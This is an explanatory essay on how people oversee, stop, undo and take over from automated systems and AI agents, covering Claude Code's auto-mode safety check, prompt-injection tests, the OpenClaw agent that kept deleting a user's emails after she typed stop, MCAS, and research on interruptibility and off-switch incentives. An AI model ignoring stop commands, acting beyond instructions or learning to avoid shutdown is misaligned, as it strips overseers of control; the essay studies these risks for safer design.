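Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without a check, because the user can review and reverse the edits. Other actions, such as shell commands, go to a model that checks them, unless one of the user's narrower rules already allows them. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them. If the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user gets manual approval prompts again.

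In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its earlier evaluation, the check correctly classed a command as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a programmer who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic offers further evidence that auto mode is safer than manual approval. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

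In a separate test by an outside firm, none of 720 attacks using hidden instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models without the check, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of the result. Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. In it, the agent follows a software package's instructions to download some files before running the package's tests, and the downloading program secretly steals the user's data.

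With auto mode, the user can still interrupt the agent, add her own bans and switch back to manual approval. But most actions no longer wait for her approval, so a command that the check wrongly allows will run even if she is away from her desk. She may also understand less about how the agent works, since each prompt showed her one of its steps. A user who approved prompts without reading them loses very little, but Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who read them carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

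#### Making prompts fewer and more informative

Better prompts can help people catch more malicious requests, at least in a short test. Hossain and colleagues split 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different kind of prompt. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, six of them malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
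|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The user could open the steps that support this. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the combined effect was uncertain, because the 95% interval ran from 20 percentage points fewer malicious approvals to 4 points more. Stating the combined effect also brought no improvement when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

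Half the requests were malicious, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A programmer who sees one dangerous command in a thousand might soon stop reading even well-designed prompts. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary how often violations occur.

With fewer and better prompts, the user keeps the final decision on the actions that matter most and sees their effects more clearly. But she has to stop and read for about half a minute each time, and her work stalls if she isn't there. She also has no say over actions that the tool classifies as harmless, because it doesn't ask her about them.

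#### What to do with doubtful actions

Either approach needs an automatic way to sort actions. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, an automated gate cut the runs in which one agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 out of 120, without human input. They suggest asking the user only when the gate lacks the evidence to decide. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether a tool should block a doubtful action or ask the user about it.

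Asking only about doubtful actions would at least make prompts rare. Suppose again that one command in a thousand is dangerous, and that a check flags 89% of the dangerous commands and 0.4% of the harmless ones. It would flag about one command in 200, and nearly one in five of those would be dangerous. People might pay closer attention to these prompts than to a long series of harmless ones, but Yan's participants still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions that a model had sent to them. When a mistake would be serious, it is safer to block the action and let the user run it herself if she wants it. Auto mode already does this for sending code or secrets outside the user's trusted systems.

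Designers can also reduce the harm a mistake can do. Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause serious damage. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Their greater willingness is reasonable under the decision rule, because isolation lowers L for every command. If the agent can access only a copy of the customer database, a programmer who approves a bad deletion loses just that copy.

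## Stopping, changing or undoing an action the system has already optimised

A user who catches a bad action in time often wants to intervene without shutting down the whole system. In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) looked for options between stopping the system completely and letting it carry on. They described interventions as rare, quick to start and immediate in effect. Herrmann later sorted them into six levels.

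### Six levels of intervention

Several examples in the table are Herrmann's, and the rest apply his levels to the same two systems.

| Level | What the user does | Automatic parking | Reordering stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system and lets it resume | Halts the car until some children have passed | Holds an order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Takes direct control for a while | Steers around the tree herself | Changes this order from 400 tins to 150 |
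| 3 | Temporarily changes data, a threshold or a rule | Makes the car turn back further from obstacles, just this once | Takes paint off the priority list for this delivery |
| 4 | Makes a trial change to see its effect | Tries a larger distance to see if the car still fits the space | Leaves out the last two weeks' sales and compares the orders |
| 5 | Changes how the system handles future cases for a time | Rules out the spaces beside next week's roadworks | Holds certain orders until a supplier has updated its warranties |
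| 6 | Changes several processes that affect one another | Delays parking one car so another can use the shared charger | Delays the paint, knowing that the brushes travel on the same lorry |

Higher levels are meant to require more mental effort. Herrmann derives the levels from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan and check what they do. Pausing takes one decision about when to resume, while a change across several processes requires the user to foresee side effects. Herrmann based this order on analysis and did not test it. It may not always hold, since steering into a tight space can take a driver more mental effort than typing in a larger distance.

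The driver can also choose which part of the system to influence. Herrmann suggests that she could keep the car off the soil around the tree by standing in front of the tree so that the sensors detect an obstacle, setting a larger turning distance, or pressing a button each time the car should change direction. Standing by the tree is the least attractive option because her safety then depends on the sensors.

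All six levels of intervention are temporary. The system stays active in the background and can take over again at once. Herrmann compares this to an office coffee machine with a knob that adds water to a single cup, so the next person still gets the usual amount. An emergency stop, in contrast, shuts a system down. Because restarting may be slow and costly, people avoid the button and let a process run even when they doubt it.

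Some controls leave it unclear whether an intervention has ended. Schmidt and Herrmann imagine a passenger in a self-driving car who presses the accelerator and then lets go. She may want the car to slow down or to return to the speed it had chosen, but she releases the pedal the same way in either case.

### What a stop command reaches

Pausing a car that is parking itself is simple because one machine carries out the movement, but a software agent may have handed parts of its work to other programs by the time its user tries to stop it.

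In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, tried to stop an agent that was deleting her email. The agent used OpenClaw software, ran on a Mac mini in her home and took her instructions through a chat app. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier messages with a shorter summary, and by her account the instruction to wait was lost. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot.

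At 6:00 p.m., a Meta AI director asked an OpenClaw agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept running deletion commands. She ran to the computer, and the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on it, according to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

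The evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, so the claim that an instruction was lost is her diagnosis, not an investigator's finding. Judging by the times in the screenshot, she noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent within about a minute. But the agent kept running until she reached the machine.

#### Messages and aborts

When a user types "stop" while an OpenClaw agent is working, the software may treat it as an ordinary message. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue* documentation, which may not match the version Yue used, the software by default delivers such a message after the agent's current tool calls finish and before the language model chooses its next step. If the run can't accept a message, the message waits until the run ends. The model then reads "stop" as ordinary text and has to respond to it correctly. In experiments, researchers have seen some models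 continue despite an instruction to stop, but late delivery is enough to explain many failures.

In an abort, the software ends the run itself instead of relying on the model to stop. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists phrases that trigger an abort when the user sends them alone. The list now includes all three that Yue typed, possibly because of her case. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on it, so a user who writes that may think she has aborted the run when she has only sent the model a message.

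Other products can mislead users in similar ways. Replit's *Message Queue* describes a feature that holds follow-up messages until the coding agent finishes its current work, so the agent doesn't act on a correction typed there until then. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code session keeps running after the user moves it to the background, so users can easily mistake closing their view of the work for stopping it.

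#### Work that continues elsewhere

Even a successful abort may end only part of the work. An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a task, and it can leave jobs in a queue or programs running in the background. The table shows how a stop command affects each of these, based on OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* and the two pages above, except for the last row, which is based on how outside services generally work.

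| Where the work is | What stops it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The main agent | The /stop command or an abort phrase | The current tool call, if the user sent only an ordinary message |
| Sub-agents | The /stop command, which also cancels their own sub-agents | All of them, after one narrower kind of abort |
| Queued jobs | The /stop command, which clears the queue | Jobs left in the queue by an abort that didn't ask to clear it |
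| Background programs | A separate command to kill each one | A script that the agent started earlier |
| Outside services | Only the service's own cancellation, if it has one | A sent email, a payment or a dispatched order |

When OpenClaw stops a whole session, it cancels queued work before active work. In the reverse order, ending the active job would free a place for the next queued job, and the agent would start working again while the session was being stopped.

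When OpenClaw's central program restarts, it automatically resumes recently interrupted sub-agents, even if someone killed the program abruptly. This is useful after a power cut, but a user who kills everything in a panic, as Yue did, and restarts the program ten minutes later could find unfinished sub-agents running again. Cancelling the work doesn't cause this problem in the same way, because the software records that the user wanted it to end.

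A good stop command therefore needs to report what it achieved. OpenClaw's command reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, and treats an incomplete cancellation as an error. A user who sees "Stopped 4, failed to stop 1" knows to keep looking, which they wouldn't know if the agent only replied "OK".

Designers can also limit how much work could continue despite a stop. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, enforce these limits with software outside the agents, and every tool call must pass through it. In one of their examples, the main agent may start at most three sub-agents, and the whole application must finish within 180 seconds and a budget of one dollar. The same software can hold an action for a person to review. They ran their prototype 150 times, but a script approved every held action, so the runs show that the software can pause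 an action but not whether a person would use the pause well.

### What undo can restore

An undo function delays the commit point, so an action that seemed final can still be reversed for a while. The length of the delay depends on how the agent made the change, which users seldom think about.

Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts, and the user can return to any of the last 100. According to Anthropic, returning to a checkpoint restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools. It does not undo changes or deletions that the agent made with shell commands, most edits by sub-agents, or changes made by other programs. By default, the saved copies are deleted after about 30 days. Steps that look almost the same in a list can therefore differ in whether a checkpoint can reverse them. For example, a user can return to a checkpoint to restore a file that the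 agent emptied with its editing tools, but not one that it deleted with a shell command.

A partial undo can leave the project in a state it was never in. Suppose the agent runs a shell command that renames a column in a database, then edits the code to use the new name. If the programmer returns to the checkpoint, the code goes back to the old name but the database keeps the new one. The program fails, although it worked both before and after the agent's change. To undo the whole change, she also needs a copy of the database from the same moment as the checkpoint. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control, which stores a project's permanent history.

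Sometimes an outside service has its own way to undo an action. A comment in one of the commands Yue's agent ran described moving old messages to the trash. Email services often keep such messages for some weeks, so she may have been able to recover some of what she lost. This kind of recovery doesn't work for an email the agent has already sent to a stranger.

Schmidt and Herrmann recognise that it may be impossible to literally reverse an action, and they ask designers to offer a way to reverse its impact. For example, once 400 tins of paint have shipped, the stock manager can return 250 of them and pay the fee.

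### Why an optimised choice is harder to change

So far we have considered an action on its own. But a service that optimises has compared many actions, chosen the best by some measure and arranged other things around it. This can make it harder to intervene even when the stop button works. The four effects below follow from how such systems work, but their size in real warehouses or cars would have to be measured. The numbers used here are invented.

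The user sees the action the system chose but not the alternatives. Suppose the warehouse component compares dozens of orders and finds that ordering 400 tins will cost $4,100 over the coming month, including storage and lost sales, while ordering 250 will cost $4,130. The stock manager sees only the order for 400. If she knew that the smaller order cost just $30 more, a vague memory of one unusual customer would be reason enough to choose it. If the next-best order cost $900 more, she'd want a better reason. Her screen looks the same in both cases, and to reject the order she has to work out a replacement herself.

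Optimisation also removes slack, the spare stock, time or space that seems unnecessary when all goes well. If the warehouse sells 30 tins a day and holds 150, the manager has five days to correct the error when the component wrongly cancels a delivery. A component that forecasts demand well may cut the stock to 30 tins, which leaves her one day. If a replacement takes two days to arrive, the shelf will be empty for a day however fast she reacts.

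That reduction can lose more money than it saves. If storing a tin costs 5 cents a day, holding 120 fewer saves $6 a day. But suppose that on one day in a hundred the component makes an error that she could correct with five days' supply but not with one, and that the uncorrected error costs $1,000 in lost sales. The extra stock would then prevent an average loss of $10 a day. Formulas for stock levels usually allow for unexpected demand, but they are less likely to allow for a mistake by the program that applies them, which is the case in which the user needs to intervene.

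Other steps soon depend on the choice. Once the component has ordered 400 tins, it may book a larger lorry, add the brushes to the same delivery and clear a shelf. Changing the order now means changing all of these. The manager may let a mistake stand to avoid that work, even though the order is no better than it was an hour earlier. A programmer has the same problem when a coding agent picks a poor structure for some data and then writes forty files that use it.

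Finally, the system may reverse the user's change. Suppose the manager cuts the order from 400 tins to 150. That night the component compares the expected stock with its target, finds it 250 tins short and orders 250 more. The component is working correctly, but it has no record that the shortage was deliberate, so it fills the gap, much as a thermostat turns up the heating when someone opens a window to cool the room.

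### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst known consequences of a system restoring its own action came from the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a simple automatic function on an aeroplane. MCAS followed a fixed rule and neither learned nor searched for the best option, so the sequence of events is easy to trace.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, explains that pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor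 still showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, one of the two sensors on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, though the last few only partly, and the aeroplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

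The pilots could have ended the cycle with a pair of cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's motor. A different crew had done so on the same aeroplane's previous flight after noticing the repeated movement. When they restored power, the problem returned almost at once, so they switched the power off again and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 also appear to have used the switches. By then the nose was already too low. Cutting power to the motor stopped MCAS, but it also took away the pilots' own electric control, which made it harder to undo what MCAS had already done, and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight data show two short electric adjustments about half a minute before impact, which suggests that the motor had power again. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down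 once more. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the crew could no longer oppose it with either the column or the electric control. All 157 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement and respond at once. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in flight. In the real emergencies, that reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The crews ["did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed"](NTSB), 

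the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said.

MCAS was not the only cause of the Lion Air crash. Indonesia's final report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). Investigators also faulted the airline's maintenance and a first officer who failed to follow a checklist that could have stopped MCAS (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). Still, a design that reverses a pilot's correction after five seconds leaves an ordinary crew very little room for error.

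### Making an override last

A service can show the manager a ranked list of alternatives with the extra cost of each, such as 400 tins, 250 tins for $30 more, and 150 tins for $90 more. The list should be short, and its entries should differ enough to matter. It should also include an order based on a different assumption, because if every alternative relies on the same two weeks of unusual sales, they will all be wrong in the same direction. An entry such as "150 tins, if the last two weeks were exceptional" gives the manager an assumption to check.

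A designer can reserve slack by setting a minimum that the optimiser must keep, such as three days' supply or half a metre of clearance around a parking car. A preference for spare stock is weaker, because the optimiser will give up the stock whenever the estimated savings are large enough. The minimum should leave the user enough time to correct an error, and that time has to be calculated for each system.

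An override also needs a stated duration. If she only changes the order to 150 tins, the component can still add 250 more overnight. Adding "and no more paint before Friday" gives it a condition it must meet whenever it recalculates. It can then rearrange the lorry and the brushes around her decision, which also avoids much of the disruption.

How an override should end depends on why the person intervened. Herrmann wants a truck's brake assistant to switch itself back on after a set time, because drivers forget to do it. MCAS switched itself back on after five seconds, with terrible results. The truck driver overrides a working system at an exceptional place, a motorway entrance, and automatic braking is safer once the truck has passed it. The pilots were overriding a system that relied on a faulty sensor, and waiting did not repair the sensor. When a user intervenes because the system is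 wrong, the system should resume only after there is evidence that the cause has gone. Boeing's redesign moved in this direction. Air101 (2019), an aviation blog, quotes a US official as saying that the new MCAS could operate only once unless the problem had been "completely resolved".

### Systems that learn from interruptions

A system that keeps learning while people use it may also learn to avoid being interrupted. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), using the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns a larger reward. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The robot may come to prefer sorting because nobody interrupts it inside.

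Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when left alone. It should come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their model, a person interrupts the system by temporarily replacing its chosen action with another, such as returning to the building.

Whether the robot meets this definition depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, the robot receives a reward r, reaches a new state s′ and adjusts the estimate:

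Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets how quickly the robot learns, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new state, whatever the robot does there. Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the robot takes next, even if a person forced that action.

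Suppose sorting earns 6 points, fetching a box earns 10, returning without one earns nothing, and γ is 1. The robot goes into the yard, and on half of its trips a person makes it return. With Q-learning, the value of going out stays at 10 because fetching is still the best action in the yard, so the robot keeps fetching boxes. With Sarsa, the value of going out is 5, the average of 10 and 0. Since sorting earns 6, the robot learns to stay inside.

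Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also showed how to repair Sarsa by having the robot update its estimate with the action it would have chosen itself instead of the forced one. The software must therefore record forced returns as forced. If it logs one as an attempt to fetch a box that brought no reward, even Q-learning will estimate the reward for fetching at only 5.

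The proof for Q-learning assumes that the robot repeatedly visits a limited set of states. It also assumes that interruptions occasionally fail while the robot learns, though ever more rarely, so that the robot keeps finding out what happens without them. Few people would accept a stop button on a car that was designed to fail occasionally. The result also covers only what a system learns. It doesn't guarantee that a stop command arrives or that stopping is safe at that moment.

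Indifference to interruption also means that people have to keep making the same correction. The Q-learning robot goes out in the rain every time, and a person has to fetch it, because the method is designed not to learn from being stopped. Herrmann wants repeated interventions to improve the system. The software can serve both aims if it logs interruptions separately and people decide what to change, for example by giving the robot a rain sensor and a lower reward for working in the wet.

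### When a system has reason to let itself be stopped

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell took a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). They asked when a system that wants to serve a person would choose to leave its off switch working. A robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It doesn't know U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The expected values are:

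- act: E[U]
- switch off: 0
- wait: E[max(U, 0)], if the person allows exactly the actions that are good for her

The value of waiting is never lower than the other two, because the person keeps the good outcomes and prevents the bad ones. It is strictly higher if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot's uncertainty about what the person wants therefore gives it a reason to defer to her.

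People make mistakes, so the general value of waiting is E[π(U) × U], where π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U. The robot should wait if this is higher than both E[U] and 0.

Suppose the warehouse component estimates a 70% chance that its order will gain $200 and a 30% chance that it will lose $300. Placing the order at once is worth 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300 = $50 on average. Waiting for a manager who always judges correctly is worth 0.7 × 200 = $140. If she judges correctly 80% of the time, whether the order is good or bad, waiting is worth $94, still more than ordering at once. If her accuracy is below about 61%, ordering without asking her is worth more on average.

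If the component is 95% sure that the order is good, the manager must be right about 93% of the time to make waiting worthwhile. Whether the system defers therefore depends on its confidence, which may be misplaced. Coding agents that overestimate their own success would often calculate that waiting is not worthwhile. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) makes a related objection, with examples in which a programmer's error in the system's model of human preferences removes the system's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

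In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth questions two other assumptions. A system might not value learning more before it acts, and even if it does, it might not expect the person's decision to reveal what she really prefers.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows about the action, but users of embedded services rarely do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a system may do better by avoiding shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. For example, a manager may cancel an order because she doesn't know, as the component does, that a supplier is about to close, though she would have wanted the order if she had known. Telling her about the supplier may not fix this, because the paper also finds that allowing a limited amount of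 communication can make the system defer less.

Most components in warehouses and cars don't fit the game, because they don't represent any uncertainty about what their users want. They minimise a developer's cost formula, and nothing in the formula makes them wait for anyone. If the stock manager should have until Friday to change an order, the developer has to build that wait into the ordering process.

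## How quickly and how well people take over

Sometimes pausing a system or changing a threshold won't help, and the user has to do the task herself. A driver watching a film on the motorway hears an alarm and has to take the wheel. A programmer comes back from lunch and finds that her agent is stuck. Both have been thinking about something else and need time before they can do the task well.

### From the alarm to steady control

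*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's takeover into perceiving the signal, processing it, choosing a response, moving the hands and feet into position, and acting. The table uses slightly different stages so that they also fit the programmer, and adds the time after the first action, when the person is still getting the task under control.

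| Stage | Driver watching a film | Programmer back from lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the alarm | Sees that the agent has stopped |
| Look | Checks the road and mirrors | Opens the changed files and the last test results |
| Understand | Realises that a crashed car blocks her lane | Realises that the agent has been rewriting the wrong function |
| Decide | Chooses between braking and changing lanes | Chooses between repairing the new code and restoring the old |
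| Act | Steers | Edits the code |
| Stabilise | Settles in the new lane at a steady speed | Gets the tests to pass and knows again what each file does |

People don't always go through these stages in order. A driver may grab the wheel before she knows what is wrong. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint note that the time drivers take to get into position hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Some experiments use a different endpoint, such as the press of a "takeover" button in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*.

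Such a button shows that the driver has taken control, but not that the driver is ready for it. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2024) studied 30 people on public roads who ended automated driving by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel. They warn that drivers may take control before they are aware of their surroundings or of a possible threat. Drivers took about 15 seconds after the request to look at the road ahead as much as they did in ordinary driving. Similarly, a user who clicks "take control" in an agent's browser window can move the mouse at once but may not know which page she is on or what the agent has already submitted.

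### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In most of the studies, the car sent a takeover request, a signal that the driver must take control, but in some the driver had to notice the danger without one. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for single test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds because the situations differed so much. For example, people in one study braked for a bright red stop sign, while those in another had a one-minute countdown.

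Comparisons within the same study show more clearly what makes drivers slower.

| Condition | Increase in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Signal only visible, compared with a sound or vibration | 1.41 seconds |
| More time available | 1.35 seconds |
| Phone or tablet in the hand | 1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds |
| First takeover, compared with the second | 1.00 second |
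| No takeover request | 0.58 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds |
| Visual task without a device in the hand | 0.29 seconds |

The figures for visible signals, closed eyes and traffic each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by driving more cautiously and becoming less absorbed in other activities.

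A slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one, because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel. A very short takeover time may mean that the driver was alert, or that she had to swerve without looking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't simply aim for the lowest average takeover time.

Takeover times also vary widely around the averages. They are right-skewed, so most drivers respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a right-skewed shape that often fits response times, about one driver in twenty would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in a hundred more than 10. The range can be wider when nothing is urgent. Calvert,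 Johnsen and George (2024), in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeover times ranged from 2 to 26 seconds.

### What two more seconds change

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, varied the warning time and looked at how well drivers responded. BMW employees sat in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while they did a visual search task on a tablet. The car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed a crash, just as the takeover request sounded. Half of the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and the other half had 7. Another group met the same scene while driving manually, without an alarm.

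Drivers given 5 seconds to take over first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27. Drivers given 7 seconds first braked after 3.10 seconds and first steered after 3.65. They let at least half of the extra 2 seconds pass before acting and used the rest for the manoeuvre. Three drivers in the 5-second group stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a car in the blind spot could have caused an accident.

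The researchers measured the roughness of each manoeuvre by its strongest acceleration in any direction. This averaged 6.8 m/s² with 5 seconds' warning and 5.7 m/s² with 7 seconds, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People who had been driving by hand reached only 2.9 and 1.8 m/s². These figures were significantly lower than those for automated driving, although the groups were small (28 people using automation and 13 driving by hand).

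Drivers who had 7 seconds to take over after automation accelerated about twice as hard as those who had 5 seconds while driving by hand, even though the first group had more time left for the manoeuvre after their first input. The two extra seconds didn't make up for what the manual drivers already knew about their speed and surroundings.

Later studies suggest that drivers need longer warnings. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses to conflicts* (2022) compares requests issued 18 seconds and 9 seconds before a possible collision and favours the earlier one. Liang and colleagues list eleven studies whose recommended warnings range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended warning leaves about 6 seconds after the driver's first input, more than twice the time the driver takes to make it. Even this may be too short, because in eight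 of the eleven studies the researchers recommended at least the longest warning they had tested, so they couldn't have found out whether a longer one was better.

A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as drivers get more warning, then slowly get worse because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They haven't fitted this curve to data.

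### Why simulator averages understate the slowest drivers

Nearly all of the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a simulator, and only five used a real car. Several features of these experiments hide slow responses.

A driver who never responds has no takeover time, and Zhang and colleagues note that researchers leave such drivers out of the average. Suppose 100 drivers get a 7-second warning, 97 respond after an average of 3 seconds, and three are still looking at their phones when the car reaches the obstacle. The reported average is 3 seconds, whether those three would have needed 8 seconds or a minute.

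Participants also get practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and a second takeover is about a second faster than a first. On the road, a critical takeover may be the driver's first in months. Volunteers in a laboratory are also usually awake, sober and expecting something to happen. Zhang and colleagues point out that a real accident may involve a driver who has fallen asleep, and say their results can't establish how much warning is safe.

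Simulators may overstate how long typical drivers need to take over, even though they can understate how long the slowest drivers need. People may respond less urgently in a simulator because they know they can't get hurt. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, which took an average of 1.14 seconds, but the people in those cars were test drivers whose job was to watch the system. *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) also mentions an earlier study in which drivers responded faster on the road than in simulators.

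Testing on a real road doesn't solve the problem of attentive participants. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in the back of a car in real Dutch traffic jams, with a steering wheel and a screen showing the view ahead. A hidden driver controlled the car, which seemed to drive itself. The assessors could take their eyes off the road, but they generally kept watching it and sometimes intervened before any request. They also wanted to know why a request had come, which suggests that giving a reason with the alarm, such as "roadworks ahead", could shorten the stage of understanding. The assessors were experts on a short ride and had to describe their thoughts aloud, so a commuter who has used the same system every day for a year may behave quite differently.

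### Coming back to a software agent

A programmer can usually pause a coding agent while she works out what it has done, but a driver can't pause a car at 120 km/h. The driver does, however, look up at a scene she knows how to read, with lanes, cars and brake lights, whereas a programmer who has been away for forty minutes may find changes in a dozen files, a failed test and a plan that the agent abandoned halfway.

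The closest measurements are of programmers returning to their own work. In *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks* (2011), Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. Programmers interrupted while editing a method (a named block of code) resumed work within a minute only 10% of the time. In Parnin's later summary of the data, programmers take 10 to 15 minutes to start editing again after returning to work. Before that, they mostly move around the code and try to remember what they were doing.

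These figures cover only the time until a programmer's first edit, which is comparable to a driver touching the wheel. They may also be too low for work done by agents, because the programmer has to learn the agent's code for the first time instead of remembering code she wrote herself. Mitchell and colleagues cite Dhanorkar and colleagues' finding that developers become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and then struggle to fix even simple problems.

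However, an agent can prepare for the user's return by stopping at a point where the program runs, and the tool can list what has changed since she last looked. Even with such help, participants in the activity-record studies who caught an error in a short web search took about four minutes to find it. Nobody seems to have measured how long a user needs to take over a long task from an agent after hours away, or compared the quality of her work with that of someone who stayed involved.

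### What happens to skill over months

A person who has had enough time to look and understand may still take over badly because she is out of practice. Routine use of AI could leave even experts out of practice.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began to use AI software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel. The clinics were part of a trial in which the doctor's access to the software depended on the date of the examination, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

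The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (of 795) to 22.4% (of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

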